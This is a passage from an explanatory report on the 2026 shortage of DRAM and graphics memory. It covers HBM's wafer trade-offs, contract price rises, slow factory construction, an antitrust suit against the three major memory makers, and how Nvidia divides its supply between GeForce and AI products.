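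Demand for DRAM was growing faster than supply, although total output did not fall. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra predicted that the industry would ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025, measured in bits. He said Micron could not meet demand in any part of the market.

### Shared wafers and factories

All DRAM starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. Machines build up the memory cells on it layer by layer over months, and a saw then cuts it into hundreds of chips. The patterns the machines print determine whether those chips will be DDR5, GDDR7 or HBM, so a wafer started as one type cannot become another. However, the cells are similar enough that a maker can use much of the same equipment for all three types and change how much of each it makes over time.

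A memory maker's equipment and cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the equipment stands, limit how many wafers it can process. Once both are fully used, it can make more of one kind of memory only by making less of another.

Products other than HBM also take capacity from graphics memory. In *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, an article for the news site Newtalk, 蘇 (2026) reported that the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce, in its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, blamed the limited output of GDDR7 on a shift of advanced production capacity to server memory and similar products. Much of that server memory is ordinary DDR5. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, need many general-purpose servers as well as AI processors, and cloud companies were ordering more memory to build those servers.

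AI companies also compete with gamers for GDDR7 itself. According to TrendForce, AI chips were the main source of demand for it, with stronger orders than the PC market. Some PC brands were reconsidering the older GDDR6 to save money, but memory makers were cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market.

Micron's results showed the shift three months before Nvidia's warning. From September to November 2025, Micron's phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, but higher prices lifted its revenue by 13%. Revenue at one of its two data center units rose 51%, with strong growth in both shipments and prices. Micron gave no separate figure for GDDR7.

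By December 2025, Micron had also agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026, so it had little freedom to move that capacity back to other memory when graphics cards ran short.

### Why HBM takes more wafer area

A wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of HBM than of DDR5. Each chip in an HBM stack needs many vertical connections and circuits to drive its many data lines, and both take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells.

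Stacking also wastes chips, because a single failure during assembly can ruin a whole stack. If each chip in a stack of twelve had a 99% chance of coming through assembly intact, the chance that all twelve did would be about 89% (0.99¹²). The maker would lose about one stack in nine, including the good chips in it.

Mehrotra said that, overall, a gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5. Micron calls this three-to-one ratio the trade ratio and expects it to rise with each new generation of HBM. By June 2026, Micron executive Manish Bhatia put it at more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

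As an illustration with round numbers, a maker might process 100,000 wafers a month, each able to yield 2,000 GB of DDR5. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, the same wafer would yield only about 667 GB of it.

| Share of wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM (million GB) | HBM (million GB) | Total (million GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 180 | 6.7 | 186.7 |
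| 20% | 160 | 13.3 | 173.3 |
| 30% | 140 | 20 | 160 |

When the maker moves 20% of its wafers to HBM, it gives up 40 million GB of ordinary memory to gain 13.3 million GB of HBM, so its total output drops by 26.7 million GB, or 13%. If each gigabyte of HBM displaced four gigabytes of ordinary memory instead of three, producing the same amount of HBM would take nearly 27% of the wafers.

An AI processor with 192 GB of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as 576 GB of DDR5, which is eighteen times the amount of memory on an RTX 5090. Each such processor does not necessarily mean eighteen fewer graphics cards, because GDDR7's fast, bulky interface circuits make it need more area per bit than DDR5, and memory makers can spread the lost capacity over phones, PCs and other products.

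Mehrotra expected annual HBM sales to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, more than the entire DRAM market of 2024.

### The rise in memory prices

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they typically negotiate with memory makers every quarter. Micron's average DRAM price rose about 20% between its summer and autumn quarters of 2025. The steepest increases came in 2026. The later figures in the table come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news item on market reports that TrendForce had collected by October.

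| Quarter | Change in DRAM prices from the previous quarter | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September to November 2025 | About +20% | Micron's own sales |
| April to June 2026 | About +80% | Reports cited by TrendForce |
| July to September 2026 | About +40% | Reports cited by TrendForce |
| October to December 2026 | About +20% | Forecast in reports cited by TrendForce |

TrendForce's own forecast for the last quarter was lower, a 10–15% increase for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). With either figure, prices would roughly triple between the first and last quarters of 2026 (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.1 ≈ 2.8, and 1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 3.0).

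The table has a gap in early 2026, when Nvidia gave its warning, but Micron's revenue helps to fill it. In December, Micron forecast revenue of $18.7 billion for the quarter that ended in late February. The full-year results reported in *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, imply that actual revenue for that quarter was about $24 billion. Quarterly revenue for the fiscal year was therefore $13.6 billion, about $24 billion, about $41 billion and $54.2 billion.

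Factories cannot raise output much at a few weeks' notice, so most of the extra $5 billion in the winter quarter probably came from higher prices. Memory prices rose faster than one of the three main makers expected, in the same weeks that Nvidia was preparing its outlook. This supports the view that memory was the scarce component behind Kress's warning, but does not prove it, because GDDR7 is only a small part of the DRAM market.

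Public figures for GDDR7 are scarcer. 蘇 gives a percentage for conventional DRAM, but for graphics memory reports only that TrendForce expected prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter. It is reasonable to assume that graphics card memory prices move in the same direction as general DRAM prices, since both depend on the same capacity, but the size of the increase could be quite different.

The makers kept much of the increase as profit. Micron's gross margin rose from 56.8% in autumn 2025 to 87% in the quarter that ended in early September 2026 (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% from July to September (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Micron's margin on consumer memory reached 88% in a quarter when its client business was the only unit to ship less memory (Tom's Hardware, *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer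 memory*).

Cloud companies could pay such prices more easily than gamers could. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending that year and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expected their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. Together, the two forecasts implied that cloud companies would more than double their spending on memory in 2027 and spend about 10% less on everything else, including processors and buildings. A budget so weighted toward memory looked hard to sustain, and by November TrendForce had lowered its forecast for the memory market.

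### Why new factories take years

A memory maker can change the mix of products in an existing factory within months, but a new factory takes years. Builders put up the shell, then fit out the cleanroom with filtered air, ultrapure water and gas supplies. Technicians then install and adjust the equipment, and the first wafers take several more months to process. In December 2025 Mehrotra said that cleanrooms were taking longer to build in all regions.

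The makers have announced these dates for new DRAM capacity. Micron's are from December 2025 and SK Hynix's from October 2026.

| Factory | Maker | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | SK Hynix | Full capacity by the end of 2026, to expand HBM4 production |
| First factory at Yongin, South Korea | SK Hynix | Output to build up in 2027 |
| First new factory in Idaho | Micron | First wafers in mid-2027 |
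| Second new factory in Idaho | Micron | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| First factory in New York State | Micron | Supply from 2030 |

None of this could have helped the supply of graphics cards in the first half of 2026, when Kress expected it to be very tight. M15X is the earliest of the new factories, and SK Hynix wants to use it for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. M15X could indirectly help the supply of GDDR7 if it kept older factories from switching more of their wafers to HBM.

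Micron's capital spending is also rising. It planned to spend about $20 billion in all of fiscal 2026, then about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone and even more in the second half. Most of the increase would reportedly pay for buildings instead of equipment, and the buildings add nothing to supply until Micron equips them.

SK Hynix told investors in October that more investment and more factories would not automatically increase supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). For decades, makers increased output by shrinking memory cells to fit more on each wafer. SK Hynix said this was becoming harder, while complex products such as HBM were using up more production resources.

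The makers also remember earlier gluts. A memory factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so makers tend to keep producing when demand weakens, and prices can collapse. This happened when sales of PCs and phones slumped after the pandemic. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts in late 2022, and Samsung followed in April 2023.

SK Hynix is now trying to avoid a repeat. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, reported for the Korean site iNews24 that the company will build the shells of new factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This shortens the wait for new capacity if demand stays high and limits the loss if demand falls.

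Memory makers have also asked customers to share the risk. Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements that require customers to pay for agreed amounts of memory whether or not they take them. Those customers have committed $32 billion up front, mostly as cash deposits. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

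Such contracts make it safer to build factories, so they should eventually increase supply, but until then they leave less for everyone else. In September, Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, published by the trade publication DIGITIMES, that long-term contracts would worsen the imbalance in 2027.

A month later, industry sources told DIGITIMES that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). This probably refers to the memory left for buyers without long-term contracts, since the makers expect their total production to grow.

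### The claim that the makers held back supply

So far the shortage seems to result from high demand and slow construction. Some buyers believe memory makers also agreed to keep supply low. On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in federal court in California. They want to represent a class of people who bought the companies' memory indirectly, for example inside a PC.

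The plaintiffs allege that the three companies earned over 91% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and conspired to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. They say that prices rose 697% in 18 months, yet none of the companies meaningfully expanded conventional capacity.

The plaintiffs' case is difficult because companies may lawfully copy their rivals. If Samsung sees SK Hynix move wafers to HBM and independently does the same, this may hurt buyers, but the companies have not made an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement, so they must point to behavior that would make little sense without one.

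On 14 November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, as LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reported. At this stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decide only whether they make a conspiracy plausible. Wise found that several of them did:

- All three companies signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of conventional DRAM.
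- Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, despite record prices.
- Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM factories.
- All three decided to stop making DDR4, an older kind of PC and server memory, within the same quarter of 2025, while it was still in wide use.
- In January 2026 all three began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them.

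Wise gave particular weight to the companies' questions to customers. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) reports that the companies asked how customers planned to use the DRAM they were ordering. The companies may have had an innocent reason to ask, such as catching buyers who ordered more than they needed, which is common in a shortage, but that would not fully explain why three rivals used almost the same wording at almost the same time.

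She did not accept all of the plaintiffs' arguments. She did not find the shift to HBM suspicious by itself, because the plaintiffs themselves said HBM was more profitable when the shift began. She also rejected their claims about DDR3, an even older product, because Micron had continued to make it. She did not rely on the companies' meetings at trade conferences.

The companies deny conspiring. They told the court that the suit was a "repackaged version" of one they had already defeated, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. In the earlier case, buyers accused the same companies of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. A lower court dismissed it, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

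The companies also argued that booming AI demand was an obvious explanation for the shortage, and that they had left the DDR4 market at different times. Wise answered that the AI boom had begun years before the companies started questioning customers.

Past convictions make the accusation easier to believe, but they are weak evidence about factory decisions in 2025 because they concern prices from more than twenty years earlier. Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. TechSpot says Micron also pleaded guilty, but the US Justice Department actually gave it amnesty for cooperating.

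The ruling does not mean the companies are guilty, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* notes. They must formally answer the complaint by 7 December 2026, and Wise has scheduled the first case management conference for 12 January 2027. Internal documents could later show whether the companies coordinated their decisions.

The public evidence on whether memory makers are restricting supply is mixed. Micron brought forward its first Idaho factory and raised its spending in December 2025, which suggests it was not. But conventional DRAM has become so profitable that one would expect at least one maker to move capacity back to it. In September, Mehrotra said that steep price rises for HBM in 2027 would narrow the gap between the profit margins of HBM and conventional DRAM, which implies that HBM was by then the less profitable of the two.

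Existing HBM contracts explain part of this. A maker that broke them might also lose its place as a supplier for the next generation of AI processors, a loss that would outweigh a year of better margins on PC memory. The makers may therefore have restricted conventional supply without any agreement among themselves, because each judged AI customers more valuable in the long run.

Even if the plaintiffs are right, AI demand would still be part of the cause, because the makers needed somewhere profitable to send the wafers. The alleged conspiracy would have worsened the shortage and raised prices. The conduct Wise considered mostly concerns HBM, older memory and factory building, not GDDR7, but a general lack of capacity would still reduce GDDR7 output.

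### Forecasts of when the shortage will ease

The makers expect the shortage to last longer than market researchers do. This is partly because the two groups define a shortage differently, since prices can stop rising while supply is still tight.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micron, 30 September 2026 | Supply much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, with no end in sight | Customers keep adding to their orders faster than makers can add cleanrooms |
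| SK Hynix, 28 October 2026 | Demand above supply through 2030 | Spending on AI data center infrastructure grows 40% a year to 2030, while factories remain slow to build |
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | Prices stabilize around the middle of 2027 | Price increases continue to shrink through early 2027 |
| TrendForce, 25 November 2026 | DRAM tight throughout 2027, with prices possibly flat in the second half | Other cloud companies take up memory that some have stopped ordering |

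The forecast from Counterpoint, a market research firm, appeared in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The same article reported that TrendForce expected general-purpose DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier. Even under the more hopeful forecasts, then, memory prices would level off but stay high.

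SK Hynix, one of the best-informed sources, makes the boldest forecast, saying its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. It also says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Some customers have asked for HBM stacks of eight chips instead of twelve so they can build more AI processors from the limited supply.

But "sold out" includes memory that customers are still negotiating to buy. SK Hynix and Micron also have an interest in predicting a long shortage while they negotiate, since a customer who expects years of scarcity will accept a higher price and a longer contract. Their statements are good evidence of current demand but weaker evidence of demand in 2029.

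TrendForce's latest forecast suggests how demand might weaken. Some cloud companies began reducing their orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Other buyers quickly took the DRAM they gave up, so it remained scarce. TrendForce nevertheless lowered its 2027 DRAM revenue forecast to $1.15 trillion, which would be 69% more than in 2026.

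Other buyers did not fill the gap for flash memory, which is used for storage in solid-state drives. At the start of October, TrendForce expected flash contract prices to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter. By late November it was predicting a surplus, with prices flat or down by as much as 5% in early 2027 and falling from the second quarter, as 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reported. Samsung and SK Hynix make both flash and DRAM. The two products have different customers and production lines, so DRAM need not follow, but the flash forecast changed direction in eight weeks, which makes forecasts that run to 2030 look less secure.

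None of these forecasts is specific to GDDR7. If cloud companies bought less server memory, memory makers could return some advanced capacity to graphics memory within months, without waiting for a new factory. They would have reason to do so only if GDDR7 earned them more than the alternatives. In late 2026, other cloud companies were still buying whatever server DRAM became available.

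## How Nvidia divides supply between GeForce and its AI products

Nvidia is one of the memory makers' biggest customers. In the year after October 2025, its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $50.3 billion to a reported $390 billion. Most of that money seems to be for AI systems, and GeForce cards probably account for only a small part. Much of it falls due in 2027 or later, and some of the increase reflects higher memory prices rather than larger quantities.

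### What the commitments count

Some of these commitments are more binding than others. Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 April 2026 says that suppliers buy materials according to criteria Nvidia sets. Nvidia can sometimes cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before placing a firm order, possibly at a cost, but other orders are binding from the start. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, mentions non-cancellable orders, premiums and deposits to secure future supply.

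The totals have appeared under several names, and one of them counts more than the others.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October 2025 | $50.3 billion | Manufacturing, supply and capacity commitments |
| 25 January 2026 | $95.2 billion | "Total supply-related commitments" |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion | Manufacturing, supply and capacity commitments |
| 26 April 2026 | $145 billion | Purchase commitments, inventory and prepayments |
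| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion | Supply and capacity commitments |
| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion | Supply commitments, according to press reports |

In February, Fortune (2026) presented the first two figures as an 89% rise in one quarter. Neither figure includes inventory. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an online summary of the filing, lists $3.5 billion of prepaid supply agreements separately from the $50.3 billion.

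The $119 billion in Nvidia's quarterly report is comparable with January's $95.2 billion and is 25% higher. The $145 billion comes from Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on which Kress said she was including inventory and prepayments, so comparing it with January's figure would overstate the quarter's growth at 52%. Inventory of $25.8 billion accounts for almost all of the difference between the two April totals.

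The big jump came in the next quarter, when Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reported $279 billion in supply commitments and described the increase as "primarily related to the procurement of memory". *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a report for the South Korean news agency Yonhap, attributed the increase mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

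November's figure is a little less certain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gave $390 billion for commitments and $540 billion for commitments to suppliers and customers together. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, wrote that the $390 billion was for supply, which would make it 40% more than in July. It may instead be an update of a broader July total of $366 billion, which also included cloud services, leases and investments. In that case, the rise was only 7%.

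Schilling's reading fits the numbers better. In July, Nvidia listed about $143 billion of commitments other than supply, including its agreements with AI cloud companies. Adding that to $390 billion gives $533 billion, close to Shilov's $540 billion.

### When the parts arrive and what they are for

Nvidia publishes the years in which it expects to pay. Between April and July, the whole net increase went into later years.

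| Payment due | As of 26 April 2026 | As of 26 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $95 billion | $92 billion |
| After January 2027 | $24 billion | $187 billion |
| Total | $119 billion | $279 billion |

By July only two quarters of fiscal 2027 remained instead of three, so the amount due per quarter rose from about $32 billion to $46 billion. Payment dates are only a rough guide to deliveries, since Nvidia sometimes pays deposits in advance. Still, two-thirds of the July total was due after the period in which Kress had hoped gaming supply might improve.

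Higher memory prices further reduce how much memory the money buys. If the price per gigabyte doubles, doubling a commitment buys no extra memory. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further the following year.

Nvidia does not divide its commitments among HBM, LPDDR and GDDR7, or among its products. The closest it comes is a sentence in the April quarterly report, which says the commitments "reflect data center-scale production and longer future ordering horizons". The size of the gaming business also sets a rough ceiling on GeForce's share:

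- Of the $279 billion, Nvidia expects to pay $267 billion in the two and a half years to January 2029.
- At its fiscal 2026 rate, gaming would bring in about $40 billion over that time. Even if parts cost every dollar of that revenue, they would make up only 15% of the $267 billion.
- In fiscal 2026, costs took up 59% of revenue in Nvidia's Graphics segment, which includes GeForce and workstation cards. Applying that percentage brings the ceiling down to about 9%.

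Expensive memory could push GeForce's share above 9%, but gaming seems unlikely to account for more than a small fraction of the total.

Nvidia can't easily move parts from one product to another after ordering them. In April 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a license to sell its H20 data center processor to China. Demand for the H20 shrank, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. The H20 uses HBM, a type of memory that does not fit on any GeForce card.

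Nvidia's own inventory is also a poor indicator of future GeForce supply. It grew from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in July, and Nvidia said the second-quarter increase was to prepare for Vera Rubin, its new data center platform.

### Revenue from each gigabyte of GDDR7

When GDDR7 is scarce, Nvidia earns more by using it in the products with the highest revenue per gigabyte. The RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has 96 GB, and US resellers charged about $8,500 for it in 2025. The table compares this card with GeForce cards at their launch list prices.

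| Card | Memory | Price | Price per GB | Cards from 96 GB | Combined price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | About $8,500 | $89 | 1 | $8,500 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 | 3 | $5,997 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $62 | 6 | $5,994 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $46 | 8 | $4,392 |
| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 16 GB | $429 | $27 | 6 | $2,574 |

One workstation card therefore brings in about 40% more than three RTX 5090s, and more than three times as much as six RTX 5060 Tis, using the same total amount of memory. The advantage over the RTX 5090 is smaller than the difference in sticker price suggests, because each workstation card uses three times as much memory.

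If GPUs were the scarce part instead, the incentive would be much stronger. The RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090 each need one GB202 chip, but the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, is priced more than four times as high.

These are the prices buyers pay, not Nvidia's revenue or profit. Board partners, distributors and shops take a share, and the price has to cover the card's many other parts. Nvidia also spends money certifying and supporting professional software, which gamers don't need.

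The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 both use GDDR7 memory, but the 5090 has sixteen 2 GB chips and the PRO 6000 has thirty-two 3 GB chips. Because these chips are not fully interchangeable, Nvidia has to decide much of the split between the two cards when it orders memory.

Rising memory costs give Nvidia more reason to favor expensive cards. A hypothetical increase of $10 per gigabyte in the price of GDDR7 would add $960 to the cost of an RTX PRO 6000, or 11% of its price, and $160 to the cost of a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, or 37% of its list price. Nvidia says its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in cost, so a cheap card with a lot of memory can quickly become unprofitable.

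Nvidia reports profits for its two segments but not for GeForce alone. In fiscal 2026, Graphics, which includes GeForce and workstation cards, had an operating profit of $9.2 billion, or 41% of revenue. GeForce's own margin could be lower if workstation cards are more profitable. Compute & Networking, which consists mostly of data center products, had an operating margin of 67%. The higher margin gives Nvidia a reason to put data centers first, but it would hardly want to abandon a business that earns billions of dollars a year.

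### The gaming and workstation figures for January

If Nvidia moved GDDR7 to workstation cards, the shift should show up in its results for the quarter that ended on 25 January 2026. Gaming revenue fell by $538 million that quarter, while revenue from Professional Visualization, which then included workstation cards, rose by $561 million, or 74%. Gaming supply was also about to tighten.

Nvidia's segment figures contain another hint. Graphics revenue exceeded the combined revenue from gaming, Professional Visualization and the small OEM and Other category. The unexplained difference was $441 million in the first half of fiscal 2026, then $899 million in the third quarter alone and $1,267 million in the fourth.

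Nvidia does not say what this revenue came from. One plausible source is RTX PRO cards for servers, which Nvidia might count as graphics products in its segments but as data center sales in its market figures. Those cards also use GDDR7, so the shift away from gaming could be larger than the Professional Visualization figure alone suggests.

But the January results do not prove that Nvidia moved memory from GeForce to workstation cards. The near-match between the two revenue changes is a slight problem for that theory, because the same memory brings in more revenue in workstation cards. At the prices in the table, the memory in $538 million worth of RTX 5090s would have earned about $760 million in RTX PRO 6000s, and the gain would have been even larger if the memory had come from cheaper GeForce cards. Workstation revenue rose by only $561 million, so either Nvidia moved less memory or something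 else caused much of the fall in gaming revenue.

Besides workstation cards, Professional Visualization includes the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI work. It began shipping in the quarter to October 2025, so the January quarter was its first full quarter of sales. It uses LPDDR memory and its own processor, and it launched at $3,999. Selling 50,000 of them at list price would bring in $200 million, more than a third of the increase.

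Nvidia credited the quarter's growth to "exceptional demand for Blackwell", which could refer to both GeForce cards and the DGX Spark, since the DGX Spark also has a Blackwell GPU. In its full-year review, Nvidia named the DGX Spark as a second cause of growth.

The time of year may also have contributed. Companies often spend their remaining annual budgets in December, while partners had already stocked up on gaming cards for the holidays. Nvidia could have met strong workstation demand without diverting supply from GeForce, particularly if it had ordered the parts months earlier.

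A partial shift of supply from GeForce to AI products seems likely, given the incentive and the later shortage, but its size is unknown. Data on GB202 unit shipments by product would largely settle the question.

### TSMC wafers and advanced packaging

VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call lists foundry capacity, power and financing as constraints alongside memory. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Huang as saying "our entire supply chain is challenged". He was discussing the AI business, though, and GeForce shares only some of that business's supply bottlenecks.

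| | GeForce RTX 50 and RTX PRO | Blackwell data center GPUs | Rubin data center GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC process | 4N, 5-nanometer family | 4NP, 5-nanometer family | 3-nanometer family |
| Packaging | Conventional | Advanced | Advanced |
| Memory for the GPU | GDDR7 | HBM | HBM |

Advanced packaging joins the GPU and its HBM stacks through very dense wiring in a single package. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and shortages of it have limited the output of AI processors in the past. GeForce GPUs don't need it, since their memory sits on the circuit board. A packaging shortage might help GeForce slightly, because Nvidia has little use for data center chips that TSMC cannot package.

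A wafer shortage is a more serious alternative explanation. TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes are closely related, so it can probably use much of the same equipment for both. A Blackwell data center processor contains two chips with roughly the combined area of two GB202s. Huang estimated in 2024 that the processor would cost $30,000 to $40,000, while two RTX 5090s have a combined list price of about $4,000. If wafers limit supply, Nvidia has a far stronger reason to favor AI products than it does when allocating GDDR7.

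Rubin should eventually ease the competition for those wafers because it uses a newer process, but that had hardly begun by October 2026. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, of which Rubin brought in about $20 billion, according to Shilov. The remaining $88 billion or so nearly matched the previous quarter's total data center revenue, so Nvidia was probably still using about as many 5-nanometer wafers for AI as before.

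Memory is a better-supported explanation for the GeForce shortage than wafer supply. Nvidia said most of its new commitments in the July quarter were for memory, and *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) called memory the biggest constraint the company had cited. Nvidia has not said how much TSMC capacity it reserves for GeForce, so wafer supply could also have limited some cards.

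### Whether Nvidia chose AI over gamers

Nvidia has not said that it favors AI customers over gamers. In January 2026, amid rumors that it was ending production of some cards, it told hardware sites that memory supply was constrained, but that it was still shipping every GeForce model and working with suppliers to get as much memory as possible. In February, Kress said Nvidia would love to have more gaming supply. In neither statement did the company explain how it divides the memory it gets.

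The claim that Nvidia puts its AI products ahead of GeForce has weaker sources than its frequent repetition suggests. The Information's February report about Nvidia's plans for GeForce relied on unnamed people. PC Gamer and GamesBeat made clear that they were inferring a link to AI. Martin, analyzing Nvidia's August remarks, argued that the company's spending power was contributing to supply shortages across the industry, but his argument concerns AI equipment, not graphics cards.

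Kress came closest to agreeing in August, when she said the AI buildout was causing much of the memory shortage. But she was defending lower profit margins, and she said the same surge in demand was both tightening memory supply and driving Nvidia's growth.

Nvidia's own documents show that it puts AI infrastructure ahead of PC graphics. Its quarterly report describes PC graphics as its "original focus" and says it is now "a data center-scale AI infrastructure company". Its commitments reflect the same priority. Nvidia had the money and the supplier relationships to sign long-term contracts for GDDR7 too. It may have done so, but any contracts it signed were too small to prevent a shortage.

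Much of what Nvidia bought, such as HBM and advanced packaging, could not have been used in a GeForce card, so putting AI first in this sense does not mean that Nvidia took parts away from gamers. AI customers did not get everything they wanted either. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. Martin put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion, over six times Nvidia's gaming revenue for fiscal 2026.

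Nvidia has more direct control over the GB202 chip than over memory production. It decides how many of those chips to sell for RTX 5090s and how many to put in workstation and server cards, and it publishes neither number.

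## Which GeForce cards were cut, delayed or brought back

A shortage of GDDR7 memory limits some GeForce cards more than others because the cards need different numbers of chips. Desktop RTX 50 cards with GDDR7 use 2 GB chips, so an 8 GB card needs four, a 16 GB card needs eight and the 32 GB RTX 5090 needs sixteen. The table shows how many cards one million of these chips can supply, and their combined price at launch list prices.

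| Card | Memory | Chips per card | Cards from one million chips | Combined list price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | 4 | 250,000 | $75 million |
| RTX 5060 Ti (8 GB) | 8 GB | 4 | 250,000 | $95 million |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 6 | About 167,000 | $92 million |
| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 16 GB | 8 | 125,000 | $54 million |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 8 | 125,000 | $94 million |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 8 | 125,000 | $125 million |
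| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 16 | 62,500 | $125 million |

The memory in one RTX 5090 is enough for four 8 GB cards, so Nvidia has reason to favor the 8 GB models if it wants to keep as many gamers and board partners supplied as it can. It would give up some revenue, because revenue per memory chip is about a third higher for an RTX 5080 or RTX 5090 than for an 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti.

The case for 8 GB is strongest with the RTX 5060 Ti, which Nvidia sells in two versions with the same GPU. Going from 8 GB to 16 GB takes four more memory chips but adds only $50 to the list price. Those four chips could instead go into another 8 GB card that sells for $379. Nvidia would need another GPU for that card, but it measures only 181 square millimeters. Four of them take up slightly less of a wafer than one GB202, the 750-square-millimeter GPU in the RTX 5090.

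### How much Nvidia has confirmed

Nvidia has acknowledged that GeForce supply is limited but has not said which cards it cut. Most of what is known comes from journalists with unnamed sources, from leakers on social media and from a Chinese trade forum.

In the table below, "reported" means a named outlet obtained the information or saw the evidence itself. "Rumored" means the claim comes from a leaker or an anonymous post, even if many sites repeated it.

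| Item | Standing in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Limited supply of GeForce cards | Confirmed by Nvidia |
| No new gaming GPU in 2026 | Reported |
| Delay of the RTX 50 refresh | Reported |
| Lower production of RTX 50 cards | Reported, without figures |
| Delay of the next generation | Reported, but the launch year of 2028 is a rumor |
| Supply cuts of 15–20% in January and 20–30% from November | Rumored |
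| End of RTX 5090 production | Rumored, and Nvidia reportedly denies it |
| RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 missing from Nvidia's store | Reported |
| Plan for a 24 GB RTX 5080, later dropped | Rumored |
| RTX 3060 back on sale in China | Reported, but Nvidia's part in it is unconfirmed |

### The report of 5 February

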